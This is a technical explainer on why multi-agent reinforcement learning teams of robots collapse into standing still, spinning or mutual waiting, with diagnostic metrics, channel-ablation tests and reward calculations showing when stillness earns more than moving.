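# Collapse to non-moving policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning: causes, diagnosis and remedies

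## Background: teams of learning agents, and what a non-moving solution is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-making programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Applications include teams of robots, air traffic flow and energy distribution. Training does not always produce a working team. Sometimes the robots stand where they started, turn on the spot, or each wait for another to go first. Sometimes they move but never use the message channel their designers gave them. Collapse means that training settles on trivial behaviour of this kind, or on an unused channel, either from the start or after earlier success.

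### Learning with one agent

At each time step an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. The rule by which it chooses, usually a neural network, is its policy. The notation $\pi(a|h)$ stands for the probability of action $a$ given the history $h$ of what the agent has observed and done so far. Training aims at a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode, possibly with later rewards discounted:

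$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ matters a good deal for agents that have to travel. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of its undiscounted value, while the penalty for the first step counts in full.

A value function predicts returns. $V(h)$ is the expected return from history $h$ onwards if the agent keeps to its policy, and $Q(h,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ and then keeps to its policy. Some algorithms learn $Q$ and simply take the action with the highest estimate; Q-learning is the best known. Policy-gradient algorithms adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ directly, along the gradient

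$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(h,a)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a|h)\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $A = Q - V$, the advantage, measures how much better an action does than the policy's average at that point. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and actions with a negative one less probable. If the moves a robot has tried so far have cost more than they brought in, the update makes moving rarer.

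An agent can learn only from actions it has tried, so it has to explore. Q-learners usually take a random action some small fraction of the time. Policy-gradient agents draw their actions from the policy, so they explore less as the policy concentrates on fewer actions. An agent that almost never moves therefore collects very little data about the results of moving.

### A team with partial sight

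The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of agents, the states of the world, each agent's possible actions and observations, and the probabilities with which the world changes state and produces observations. The team shares a single reward that depends on the state and all the agents' actions, but each agent chooses its actions using only its own history. Finding an optimal solution is NEXP-complete (roughly, doubly exponential in the worst case), and Amato knows of no multi-agent algorithm that is guaranteed to reach the global optimum under partial observability. Practical methods search locally, so the solution they reach can depend on their starting point.

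In a made-up example, two robots start in the middle of a corridor, with one goal pad five steps to the left and another five steps to the right. In each episode, a coin toss decides which pad is live. Only robot 1 can see which pad that is, and neither robot can see the other. The team earns a reward of 1 if both robots stand on the live pad within eight steps, and loses 0.02 for every step a robot takes. Each robot's walk to a pad therefore reduces the team's reward by 0.1, and neither robot has time to try both pads.

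Standing still earns 0. If robot 1 walks to the live pad and robot 2 guesses, the team averages 0.3. If robot 2 always goes left and robot 1 moves only when the left pad is live, the average rises to 0.35. This is the task's scripted floor, the score of the best hand-written policy that uses no messages. If robot 1 could tell robot 2 which pad to go to, they would earn 0.8 every time.

### How the team trains

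The simplest method is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This environment changes whenever a teammate learns, which is called non-stationarity. For example, the value robot 1 learns for walking to the live pad depends on how often robot 2 was going there at the time. Independent Q-learning may fail to converge for this reason, but independent policy gradients lead to a local optimum. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that agents which each follow their own gradient, simultaneously and on the same episodes, make exactly the updates that a central learner would make for the same separate policies. They therefore reach the same local optimum as a central learner that starts from the same place. The updates match because the log-probability of a joint action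 is a sum with one term per agent, and an agent's parameters appear only in its own term. However, the gradient estimates get worse as the team grows. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cites a result by Ryan Lowe and colleagues that, in a simple setting with two actions per agent, the chance that a single-sample estimate points in the right direction shrinks in proportion to $0.5^N$ for $N$ agents.

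Centralised training with decentralised execution lets the training algorithm use information that the agents will lack when they act, such as the true state or their teammates' observations. A common arrangement is a critic, a value network that sees the whole team and evaluates its actions during training. After training, engineers discard the critic and each agent acts on its own history. One motive is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to a shared reward. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* that a single shared reward does not distinguish an agent that earned it from one that acted unhelpfully. Nor does it penalise a lazy agent, one that contributes little because its teammates' work already earns the reward. However, according to Amato, centralised critics are equivalent in theory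 to independent ones under mild assumptions, and in practice they often perform about the same or sometimes worse. A critic that sees the true state but not the agents' histories can be wrong, because it assigns no value to actions that gather information the state already contains.

With parameter sharing, all agents use one network, which trains on data from all of them. They can still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers often add an identifier to each agent's input so that the agents can specialise. When nothing distinguishes the agents, sharing can lower the team's payoff. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if both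 serve the same group. Taxis that share a policy do best when each independently picks a group by tossing a fair coin, which gives an average payoff of 1.5. As long as one taxi does this, the other cannot raise the average by changing its own policy.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. It takes the ratio $\rho$ of an action's new probability to its old one and maximises

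$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

With the clipping parameter $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a good action from 0.10 stops improving the objective once it passes 0.12, so the policy tends to change in small steps. Clipping guards against overly large updates but does not correct their direction, so a team drifting towards standing still will get there in smaller steps. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) adds a critic that sees the whole team, while independent PPO (IPPO) relies on each agent's own history. Amato reports that both do very well on the standard benchmarks and usually perform alike.

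### Messages as actions

If robot 1 in the corridor knows something that robot 2 needs, a designer can give robot 1 a second set of actions for communicating it. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) defines a communication action as one that other agents observe but that has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. A message therefore has no meaning until robot 2 happens to act on it in a useful way. The paper proposes two methods for learning to communicate, and both are still used as baselines ten years later.

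Reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL) treats a message like any other action. Each agent has a recurrent Q-network with separate outputs for movements and messages, and the chosen message becomes part of its teammates' input at the next step. The sender learns from reward alone, which is hard at first. Foerster and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which each agent sees a random bit, and the reward is +1 or −1 depending on the two bits and the receiver's action. Until the receiver can decode the messages, the average reward is 0 for every message, so the sender's expected learning signal is also zero.

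Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) connects the agents' networks during training. The sender outputs a real number, noise is added, and the result passes through a logistic function into the receiver's network. The receiver's error flows back along the same connection, so the sender learns which way to change its message to reduce that error. After training, a threshold at zero turns the number into a single bit.

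The original experiments favoured DIAL. In a riddle where three prisoners can signal only through a light switch, both methods learned the optimal policy within 5,000 episodes. With four prisoners, RIAL without parameter sharing did no better than agents with no channel. In another task, the agents had to tell each other which handwritten digit they saw, one bit at a time. DIAL solved it, but RIAL failed to learn. DIAL does not do better on every task, though. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, reran both methods on a simulated task in which a drone sees which of four sectors holds the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there. RIAL reached a success rate of 0.998 and DIAL, with its original discretisation, 0.991. Other teams end in a babbling equilibrium, where the messages carry no information and the listener rightly ignores them.

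### Equilibria and local optima

An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. A local optimum is a setting of the networks' parameters from which no small change, by one agent or by several together, raises the expected return. A team can be at an equilibrium or a local optimum and still have a low return.

The corridor makes this concrete. Let $p$ be the probability that robot 1 sets off for the live pad, and $q$ the probability that robot 2 sets off for a pad picked at random. The expected return is

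$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}pq - 0.1p - 0.1q$$

and its slope in $p$ is $q/2 - 0.1$. Robot 1 therefore gains by walking more often only if robot 2 sets off more than a fifth of the time, and the same holds the other way round. If both start below a fifth, gradient ascent lowers $p$, which makes walking a worse bet for robot 2, which lowers $q$, and so on down to zero. There both robots stand still and earn 0, although walking every time would have earned 0.3. A robot that now sets off by itself only pays for the walk. A working message channel would replace $pq/2$ by $pq$ and bring the threshold down to a tenth, but the channel can acquire a meaning only while both robots still walk.

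Peshkin and colleagues proved the general point: every strict equilibrium, meaning one where any agent that deviates makes things strictly worse, is a local optimum for gradient learning. They illustrate poor equilibria with a game from Craig Boutilier. The first agent picks either a safe branch worth 5, or a risky one worth 10 if both agents then choose the same action and −10 if they do not. As long as the second agent chooses either action with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, the risky branch is worth at most 5, and the first agent has no reason to enter it. The second agent's choice then never matters, so nothing pushes it to commit. (Relative overgeneralisation is the name for learners' preference for an action that is safe with any partner over one that is best with the right partner.)

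A local optimum is not always an equilibrium, because one agent might still gain by changing its policy a lot. Emmons and colleagues showed that when interchangeable agents share one policy, every local optimum among the shared policies is an equilibrium. No agent can then improve the result alone, however far it departs from the shared policy.

### Three forms of non-moving solution

A non-moving solution is a policy that training has settled on and that produces no useful displacement. The agents may stand still, spin in place or wait for each other forever.

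Standing still is the best-documented non-moving solution. The robot's motor commands stay at or near zero whatever it observes. In the drone task of Chauhan and Bera, the vehicle has 160 steps to reach the goal and receives a penalty of 0.004 per step. Without messages, the vehicle learned to stand still. Its success rate was 0.000 over 25 runs, and its return was exactly −0.640, the total penalty for 160 steps. It could have done better without messages, since a hand-written controller that also received none and simply drove to the centre of one sector succeeded in about 24% of episodes.

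A robot that spins in place runs its motors and changes its heading, but its position stays the same. This counts as a non-moving solution only if the robot never goes on to travel, since turning can be useful. In *Learning Object-conditioned Exploration using Distributed Soft Actor Critic* (2020), for example, a navigation agent learned to travel in straight lines and then circle for a 360° view of its surroundings. There is less published evidence on spinning as a non-moving solution, and explanations of it rest more on inference than on measurement.

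In mutual waiting, each agent has learned to move only after another has moved or signalled, so no agent goes first. Suppose both corridor robots can send messages, and each moves and sends its own message only after receiving one. A log of their positions would look the same as standing still, but the policies contain the right movement, and an experimenter can start the team by injecting a single message.

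### Teams that never moved, and teams that stopped

Some teams never learn to move, while others learn and then stop, and videos of their final policies may look identical. A team that never moved probably had too few episodes in which moving was rewarded, which suggests a problem with the rewards or exploration. If the team once moved well, the task was learnable as it stood, and the cause is more likely something that happened during training. Copies of the networks saved during training will usually show which case it is.

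A run can also just be slow. In Chauhan and Bera's experiments, the learned channel used only one of its four symbols until roughly 2 million steps, and a channel that looked like a complete failure at a success rate of 0.38 reached 0.98 by 13 million steps.

Convergence doesn't distinguish success from failure, because a team that stands still can also produce a very flat learning curve. While its partners are inactive, each agent's best reply is to stay inactive, so the updates keep bringing every policy back to the same point and returns hardly vary between episodes. The vehicle without messages had also settled, at −0.640 per episode.

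## How to tell that a run has collapsed, and where to look for the cause

The learning curve alone cannot show whether a run has collapsed, so a diagnosis has to start from what the agents did. This requires a log of positions, headings, messages and separate reward terms for every step of about a hundred test episodes, at several saved checkpoints. Movement should be checked first, then the score, then the communication channel, because the channel is hard to judge while no agent is moving.

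### Movement

Let $x_t$ be a robot's position and $\theta_t$ its heading at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps. The basic measures are

$$D = \lVert x_T - x_0 \rVert, \qquad L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert, \qquad \Theta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} |\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}|$$

$D$ is the net displacement, $L$ the path length and $\Theta$ the accumulated turning, counting each change of heading the short way round. The straightness index $S = D/L$ is 1 for a straight drive and near 0 for a path that ends close to where it began. A robot that stands still has $D$, $L$ and $\Theta$ all near zero. If it spins on the spot, $\Theta$ grows while $L$ stays small, and $S$ is then a meaningless ratio of two rounding errors. If it drives in circles, $L$ is large and $S$ is near zero. For example, a robot that circles at 0.5 m/s with a radius of 0.2 m covers 30 m in a minute and makes about 24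 full turns, but never gets more than 0.4 m from its starting point, so $S$ is at most 0.013.

A robot that drives to a pad and back ends with $D = 0$, so it has a low $S$ even though it isn't circling. Computing $S$ over short stretches helps. *Physical crowding truncates intrinsic Lévy-like motility into caste-specific movement regimes*, a study of termites, averages $S$ over five-second windows that start one second apart. According to *Evolution of dispersal capacities during range expansion*, $S$ is reliable for directed walks but inapplicable to random trajectories. A random walk of $n$ equal steps typically ends about $\sqrt{n}$ steps from its start, so $S$ shrinks as the recording gets longer, and an untrained policy that jitters can look like one that circles. Summing the signed changes of heading separates the two, because left and right turns cancel in jitter and add up in a circle.

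The freezing rate is the share of timesteps in which a robot's speed is below a low threshold:

$$F = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\left[\lVert v_t \rVert < v_{\min}\right]$$

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, used this measure for a robot crossing a dense crowd, and their trained policy stayed below 1%. The measure counts a robot that spins on the spot as frozen, but also one that has stopped at its goal, so counting should end on arrival. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends publishing such thresholds with the results and showing distributions as well as averages. It also recommends counting failures to progress, which are periods of a set length in which the robot gets no closer to its goal. This count detects circling without measuring angles.

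Whether a spinning robot counts as stuck can depend on the progress check used. Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package for robots, has two. By default, the simpler one requires a robot to move 0.5 m within 10 seconds, which a spinning robot fails to do. The other, *PoseProgressChecker*, also accepts a rotation of 0.5 radians (about 29°) in the same time, so a spinning robot passes indefinitely. Measures of turning per metre, such as the path irregularity in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026), suit a robot that wobbles as it travels, but not one that spins on the spot, because they divide by a distance close to zero.

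Even obvious circling may be the right behaviour, so whether a movement pattern is a collapse depends on the score. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), small wheeled robots with evolved controllers had to find a food patch and stay on it. They stayed by circling within it, and left it less than once per episode on average.

### Score

A return is hard to interpret without reference points, and the easiest to obtain is the do-nothing return, which a policy earns by never moving. You can measure it with a few lines of code and often predict it with arithmetic alone, like the −0.640 in Chauhan and Bera's drone task. If a trained team's return matches it to the third decimal and hardly varies between episodes, the team is almost certainly not moving. A spinning robot can also match it if the task penalizes time but not motor effort, which is another reason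 to check the turning figures first.

The scripted floor also keeps a method from looking impressive only because its baseline has collapsed. Chauhan and Bera's vehicle succeeded in 98.3% of episodes with the learned channel and in none without messages, so the channel appears to add 98 percentage points. Compared with the scripted driver, it adds 74. But the script has to be good. Theirs drives to the centre of a sector, which is enough to find the goal if the sector is the right one, because the goal is always within 0.64 m of a sector's centre and the vehicle can sense it from 0.7 m. The vehicle has no time to try a second sector.

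In the corridor example, standing still earns 0 and the best plan without messages earns 0.35, which is the floor. A team that averages 0.30 is moving but has not found that plan. Only a score above 0.35 is evidence that the robots communicate. Successes should be counted separately from the reward, because extra rewards for partial progress can raise the return of a team that never finishes.

### Channel

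A working channel needs positive signalling, where the speaker's messages depend on what it has observed, and positive listening, where the listener's actions depend on the messages. Counting symbols tests neither directly but is a quick first check. If the speaker sends symbol $m$ with frequency $p(m)$, the message entropy and the perplexity are

$$H = -\sum_m p(m)\ln p(m), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{H}$$

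Many discrete channels have a codebook, a list of vectors with one entry per symbol. *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?* (2026) interprets perplexity as the effective number of codebook entries in use. Four equally frequent symbols give a perplexity of 4. If the speaker sends one symbol 97% of the time and the other three 1% each, the perplexity is only 1.18, although all four symbols are used. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) gives an example of two fully used codebooks with perplexities of 10.00 and 1.02, and therefore recommends reading perplexity together with the share of entries used.

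A message perplexity of 1 means that the channel carries no information. A high perplexity doesn't show that it carries any, since a speaker that picks symbols at random reaches the maximum. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that the entropy of the messages for a given observation, $H(M|O)$, is also insufficient by itself, because it is low for a speaker that always sends the same message. Subtracting it from the overall entropy of the messages, $H(M)$, gives the mutual information between message and observation, $I(M;O) = H(M) - H(M|O)$, which is zero for both speakers.

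An alternative that is easier to interpret is to guess a hidden fact from the symbol and compare the accuracy with that of always choosing the most common answer. Chauhan and Bera found that the drone's messages improved accuracy by 17.6 percentage points for the goal's sector and 16.7 for the direction the vehicle had to steer, but gave almost no gain for whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way.

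### Informative messages that nobody used

All of this evidence concerns the speaker, and Lowe and colleagues showed that such evidence can be badly misleading. Two agents played a game in which each picked one of several actions, and the combination determined both payoffs. In every round, the experimenters filled a new payoff table for each agent with draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, and showed both tables to both agents. Before acting, each agent could send the other a message without reducing its own payoff. The tables had 2, 4 or 8 actions per agent, with 4, 6 or 10 possible messages, and the agents learned by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method.

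Lowe and colleagues questioned a measure called speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. After training, it was clearly positive, and at least one agent seemed to announce what it was about to do. They then repeated the training with each message replaced by a random symbol before it reached the partner, and speaker consistency barely changed.

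| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output never trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The effect came from the architecture, in which each agent's actions and messages shared the same hidden layers. Those layers had learned to sort situations by the action to take, so even an untrained message output would send different symbols for different actions. With a separate network for messages, the effect almost disappeared.

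To find out whether anyone was listening, Lowe and colleagues measured the causal influence of communication. They held the listener's observation $o$ fixed, fed in every possible message in turn, and recorded how the probabilities of its actions changed. With $p(m)$ as the speaker's message probabilities in that game, the influence is

$$\sum_m p(m) \sum_a \pi(a|o,m)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|o,m)}{\sum_{m'} p(m')\,\pi(a|o,m')}$$

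averaged over many games. It is zero if the listener ignores the message. (Their published values are higher by the logarithm of the number of messages, so 1.386, which is $\ln 4$, stands for no influence in the smallest game.) Over 1,000 test games per size, they measured 1.408 against a minimum of 1.386, 1.797 against 1.792, and 2.303 against 2.303. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the influence was within 2% of the minimum.

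These were one-round games with partly conflicting interests, quite different from tasks where a team of robots shares a reward. But shared layers are common in robot policies too, so an apparently meaningful code needs the same check. The one-step measure can miss a listener that stores a message and acts on it later. A better test for robots is to change the message and compare their final positions.

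### Cutting the channel

The simplest intervention is to replace every message in a trained team with a constant. Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) tested this and two other replacements in *Latent Telepathy*. A stationary scout could see which of two corridors contained a hazard, and a second robot had to choose a corridor without seeing it. The trained policies chose correctly every time with intact messages, 50.7% of the time with the content set to zero, 49.2% with real messages from another episode, and 45.8% with noise of the same scale. The result is clear because all three ways of destroying the content reduced accuracy to about chance.

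Smaller drops are harder to interpret. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) applied the same test to a grid task, and success fell from 89.4% to 88.6%. When agents saw only part of the grid, it fell from 31.89% to 30.26%. The paper takes these results as confirmation that the agents actively use the messages. With 1,000 independent test episodes per condition, however, the standard error of the 0.8-point difference would be about 1.4 points, so a drop of that size could easily be chance.

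A large drop can also mislead. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so a team may do worse when its messages are replaced with zeros even if the original messages were meaningless. Shuffling real messages between episodes avoids most of this problem because the listener still receives familiar messages. Lowe and colleagues prefer to train a second team from scratch without a channel. *RAVEN* (2026) reports both controls, and in one of its navigation tasks the team retrained without messages scored 9.82 points lower, with a deficit on all ten seeds. But a team retrained without messages may itself collapse, as Chauhan and Bera's did, so its score still needs to be compared with the scripted floor.

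A team that ignores its communication channel may still be performing well. Three runs of the food-seeking robots in *The value of information and the emergence of communication* did not differ significantly in fitness. In one run, a robot signalled during 96% of its time on the food and 1.3% of its time elsewhere. In another, the robots never signalled and each searched alone. When the experimenters gave the robots a compass that led them to the food, signalling disappeared and performance rose.

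### Judging too early, or from too few runs

Chauhan and Bera exclude all readings from before 15 million steps because their learned channel started with a perplexity of 1.00 and looked like a failure early in training, although it later succeeded. It is safest to fix the training budget in advance and withhold judgement while the score is still rising. The entropy of the agents' action choices helps to show whether waiting is worthwhile, because a policy that has stopped trying alternatives is unlikely to recover by itself. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, the entropy of the route choice fell to about $10^{-6}$ while the robot was still guessing at chance level.

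Runs that differ only in their random seed can end with quite different results. Chauhan and Bera also trained two robot arms to carry a bar to a target that only one of them could see, and the 25 seeds fell into two clusters, one of which mostly failed. In such cases, few runs score near the average. They therefore report the interquartile mean alongside the ordinary mean, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends. The interquartile mean is the average of the runs that remain after dropping the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters. For the arms without messages, the mean success rate was 0.494 and the interquartile mean was 0.368. For arms with a scripted sender, the figures were 0.936 and 1.000.

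The interquartile mean can hide collapsed runs, as the scripted sender's perfect score suggests. Suppose that 16 of 20 seeds solve a task and score 1, while 4 stand still and score 0. The mean is 0.80, which no run achieved. The interquartile mean is 1.00, because it drops the lowest quarter of the scores, including all 4 collapses. A study of collapse should report that 4 of 20 runs collapsed, preferably with a plot of every seed. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score. In that plot, a long flat stretch separates the two clusters.

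Deep reinforcement learning papers typically use 3 to 10 runs. If a method collapses on one seed in five, three runs will all look healthy about half the time, ten runs about 11% of the time and twenty runs about 1%. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives numbers of a similar size for estimating performance. For one Q-learning agent on a small navigation task, about 20 runs gave accurate bootstrap confidence intervals and 30 gave an accurate mean. Scores should also come from the end of training, because some papers report the best score reached during training, which would count a team that learned to move and then stopped as a success.

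The log itself may be wrong. *How to stabilize your runs in MARL*, a blog post by the practitioner boxingbytes, describes a team of food-gathering agents whose results differed wildly between identical runs. The code never logged some episodes in which agents survived to the end, and it counted others twice. boxingbytes also randomised the starting positions and retuned the rewards, so it is unclear how much of the instability came from the logging errors. The same bug would do more harm in a navigation task, because a team that stands still runs every episode to the time limit, and those episodes would go missing. A quick test is to log a do-nothing policy and compare its return with one calculated by hand. boxingbytes recommends starting with one environment on a CPU and a deterministic policy, and checking that the same seed reproduces the same trajectory.

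### Tests that separate the causes

Once the collapse is established, the remaining work is to change one thing and train again, on several seeds.

To test whether a particular penalty is causing the collapse, the experimenter sets it to zero and changes nothing else. The runs should be compared on success or distance travelled, because the return rises automatically when a penalty is removed. Removing all the penalties at once may get the robots moving, but it doesn't identify the one responsible. A negative result is also informative. Wang and colleagues varied the hazard penalty, among other settings, and looked elsewhere for the cause after every configuration ended in the same policy.

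*Scripting the partner* means having a hand-written controller play one robot's part correctly in every episode while the other robot learns. In the corridor, if a scripted robot 1 always walks to the live pad, walking is worthwhile for robot 2 even if robot 2 rarely walks at first. If a robot learns with a scripted partner but not with another learner, the problem comes from the two learning together. If it stands still even with a scripted partner, the problem is in its own rewards, exploration or motor control.

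*Replacing the channel with a perfect one* means giving the listener the hidden fact itself, without noise, instead of the learned message. If the team then succeeds, movement and rewards are adequate and the difficulty is in learning the messages. If it fails, a better channel will not help, as Wang and colleagues found with velocity-controlled robots. Failure alone doesn't show whether the agents never try the right movement while exploring or are penalized too heavily for it, so this test works best after the penalty test.

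*Restart from a trained partner.* The experimenter first trains a listener with a scripted speaker, then loads that listener into a new run in which the speaker has to learn. If this succeeds, the channel can carry a usable code, and the speaker can find it when the listener already responds to messages. Chauhan and Bera's channel improved markedly after such a restart, but they note that the restart also carried over both agents' motor skills and the critic, and doubled the total training time. A fair control therefore gives the original run the same number of extra steps.

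The table lists the causes in the order they are usually suspected. They can occur together, so if a test restores only part of the score, the next row is still worth checking.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely cause | Test that separates it from the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes missing, or a do-nothing policy logs the wrong return | Faulty logging | Log a scripted policy with a known result |
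| Low score that is still rising; action choices still varied | Slow learning | Train to the budget fixed in advance |
| $L$ and $\Theta$ near zero; return equal to the do-nothing return | Moving costs more than it earns | Remove the penalty on time or movement |
| $L$ and $\Theta$ near zero after early attempts that failed for lack of a partner | Acting alone is punished | Script the partner |
| $L$ and $\Theta$ near zero, but the robots move if a partner moves or signals | Mutual waiting | Inject one message, or move one robot by hand |
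| $\Theta$ large with $L$ near zero; $L$ long with $S$ near zero; or the same route every time | Exploration never tries the useful movement | Replace the channel with a perfect one |
| Robots travel, but success stays near the scripted floor and shuffled messages change nothing | Speaker and listener have found no shared code | Restart from a trained partner |
| Good team score, but one robot has a high freezing rate | Idle teammate | Replace that robot with a do-nothing policy and see whether the score falls |
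| Score rose, then fell; older checkpoints still move | Instability during training | Resume from the last good checkpoint with smaller updates |

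## When standing still earns more than moving

A team may stand still because doing so earns more reward than moving. An engineer can check this with a short calculation before examining the learning algorithm.

### The stillness condition

Suppose an episode lasts at most $H$ steps and ends early if the robot reaches its goal. Every step costs $c$, whether or not the robot moves, and success pays $R$. A robot that stands still earns $-cH$. A robot that sets off succeeds with probability $p$, after $T$ steps on average, and otherwise pays for all $H$ steps. Let $K$ be the expected extra cost of moving, such as motor effort, collisions or penalties for driving the wrong way. The moving robot's expected return is

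$$p(R - cT) - (1-p)\,cH - K$$

and it beats $-cH$ only if

$$p\,\bigl(R + c(H-T)\bigr) > K$$

For example, if $H = 160$, $c = 0.004$, $R = 1$, $T = 100$ and $p = 0.25$, the left side is $0.25 \times 1.24 = 0.31$, so moving is better than standing still as long as $K$ is below 0.31.

The step cost is on the left side, where it favours moving, because a robot that succeeds stops incurring it. A penalty for time therefore can't make standing still the better choice by itself; only a penalty for movement can. The corridor robots lose 0.02 for each step they walk and nothing for waiting, so this penalty belongs in $K$, as do penalties for attempting a joint task without a partner. *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence* (2025) separates the two kinds of penalty in its reward. Until it arrives, a robot loses 0.5 per step whether it moves or waits, and a moving robot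 loses up to 0.5 more if others use the same path. If half the team is on that path, a moving robot loses 0.75 per step instead of 0.5, and $K$ consists of the extra 0.25 from each such step.

Discounting makes the condition harder to meet, because the robot is penalized for moving before it receives the reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit on $K$ in the example falls from 0.31 to about 0.11.

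The quickest check is to score a scripted driver with the training reward and compare its return with the return from doing nothing. If the script earns more, the reward favours moving and the fault lies in exploration or learning. If it earns less, the reward, or at least the script, needs changing.

### When every failing policy earns the same

Moving doesn't change the robot's expected return when the current policy and all nearby policies always fail ($p = 0$) and movement carries no penalty ($K = 0$). Adding a per-step penalty makes no difference, since every failing policy incurs the full $cH$. The expected gradient is zero, so the robot's behaviour depends on its initial weights and on noise, and it may well jitter instead of standing still.

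*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) studies warehouse robots on grids. The robots are rewarded for reaching a goal for the first time and for all being on their goals at once. In one layout, two robots have to pass through a corridor too narrow for both, so one must wait outside or back out. If neither ever reaches its goal, two robots that stand face to face until the 100-step limit earn no less than two that move back and forth.

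When standing still earns the same reward as moving without reaching a goal, the remedy is different from when standing still earns more. There are no penalties to cut, so the robots need to experience some success, for example by starting closer to their goals. Adding even a tiny penalty on motor effort to make the motion smoother makes standing still earn more.

### The vehicle that stood still

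In the best-measured case, Chauhan and Bera's ground vehicle stood still without messages and earned −0.640 per episode, although a script that guessed a sector succeeded in 24.2% of 512 episodes. Which reward term made driving earn less than standing still?

The specification of this arena lists only three reward terms: 1.0 for success, 0.35 per metre of progress and the step cost of 0.004. There is no collision penalty, and a penalty for dropping things applies only in the other two arenas. The argument above rules out the step cost as the cause. The other arenas also have the same step cost, and teams without messages succeeded there in 49.4% and 99.9% of episodes. That leaves the progress term, which presumably rewards the vehicle for approaching the goal and penalises it for moving away. Chauhan and Bera call the outcome a "shaping equilibrium", which suggests the same cause, but they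 report no run without the progress term.

A rough calculation suggests that guessing a sector and driving to it would still have earned more than standing still. The paper doesn't give the vehicle's starting position, so assume it starts in the middle, 1.9 m from the centre of each sector. Driving to the right sector earns about 0.54 in progress rewards. Driving to a neighbouring sector loses about 0.28, because the vehicle ends up 0.79 m further from the goal, and driving to the opposite one loses 0.67. The average, $K$, is a loss of about 0.17. The left side of the condition is at least 0.242, even if a successful drive takes all 160 steps. On these assumptions the script earns more than −0.640, so standing still is a local optimum rather than the best policy.

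Short drives look much worse than long ones. A vehicle that drives half a metre from the middle can't reach any goal, and its average distance from the four sector centres grows by about 3 cm whichever direction it takes, so it loses about 0.01 in reward. Only drives of roughly a metre or more can succeed, so a vehicle that makes only short drives while exploring would learn that driving is slightly bad. This is an inference, and it assumes that the vehicle starts in the middle, which is uncertain. At top speed the vehicle can cover 6.4 m, enough to visit a second sector from the middle, yet the script never reached one. Perhaps the vehicle starts further out, or drives well below top speed.

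We therefore cannot tell from the paper which reward term is responsible. Knowing the scripted driver's return would help a great deal, but Chauhan and Bera give only the driver's success rate. Retraining the vehicle with the progress term set to zero would also be useful.

### Freezing in crowds

A robot that has to cross a crowd may stop and stay stopped. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and Shen, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments*, a survey of 138 works, still treat it as a particular challenge of moving surroundings. For a robot trained by reinforcement learning, it is the same sum with collisions in $K$. If a trip causes $q$ more collisions on average than standing still, and each costs $C$, moving pays only if

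$$C < \frac{p\,\bigl(R + c(H-T)\bigr)}{q}$$

In a made-up example with $R = 1$ and no step cost, a beginner that succeeds on 10% of trips and averages 0.8 collisions per trip should stand still if $C$ exceeds 0.125. A skilled robot with 95% success and 0.05 collisions per trip should keep moving up to $C = 19$. With a penalty of 1, the skilled robot still does better by moving, but the beginner may never become skilled.

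Robots without a learned policy also freeze. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a standard geometric method, considers only velocities that avoid a collision, and in a dense crowd zero may be the only one. ORCA uses no reward, but the effect is the same as that of an infinite $C$.

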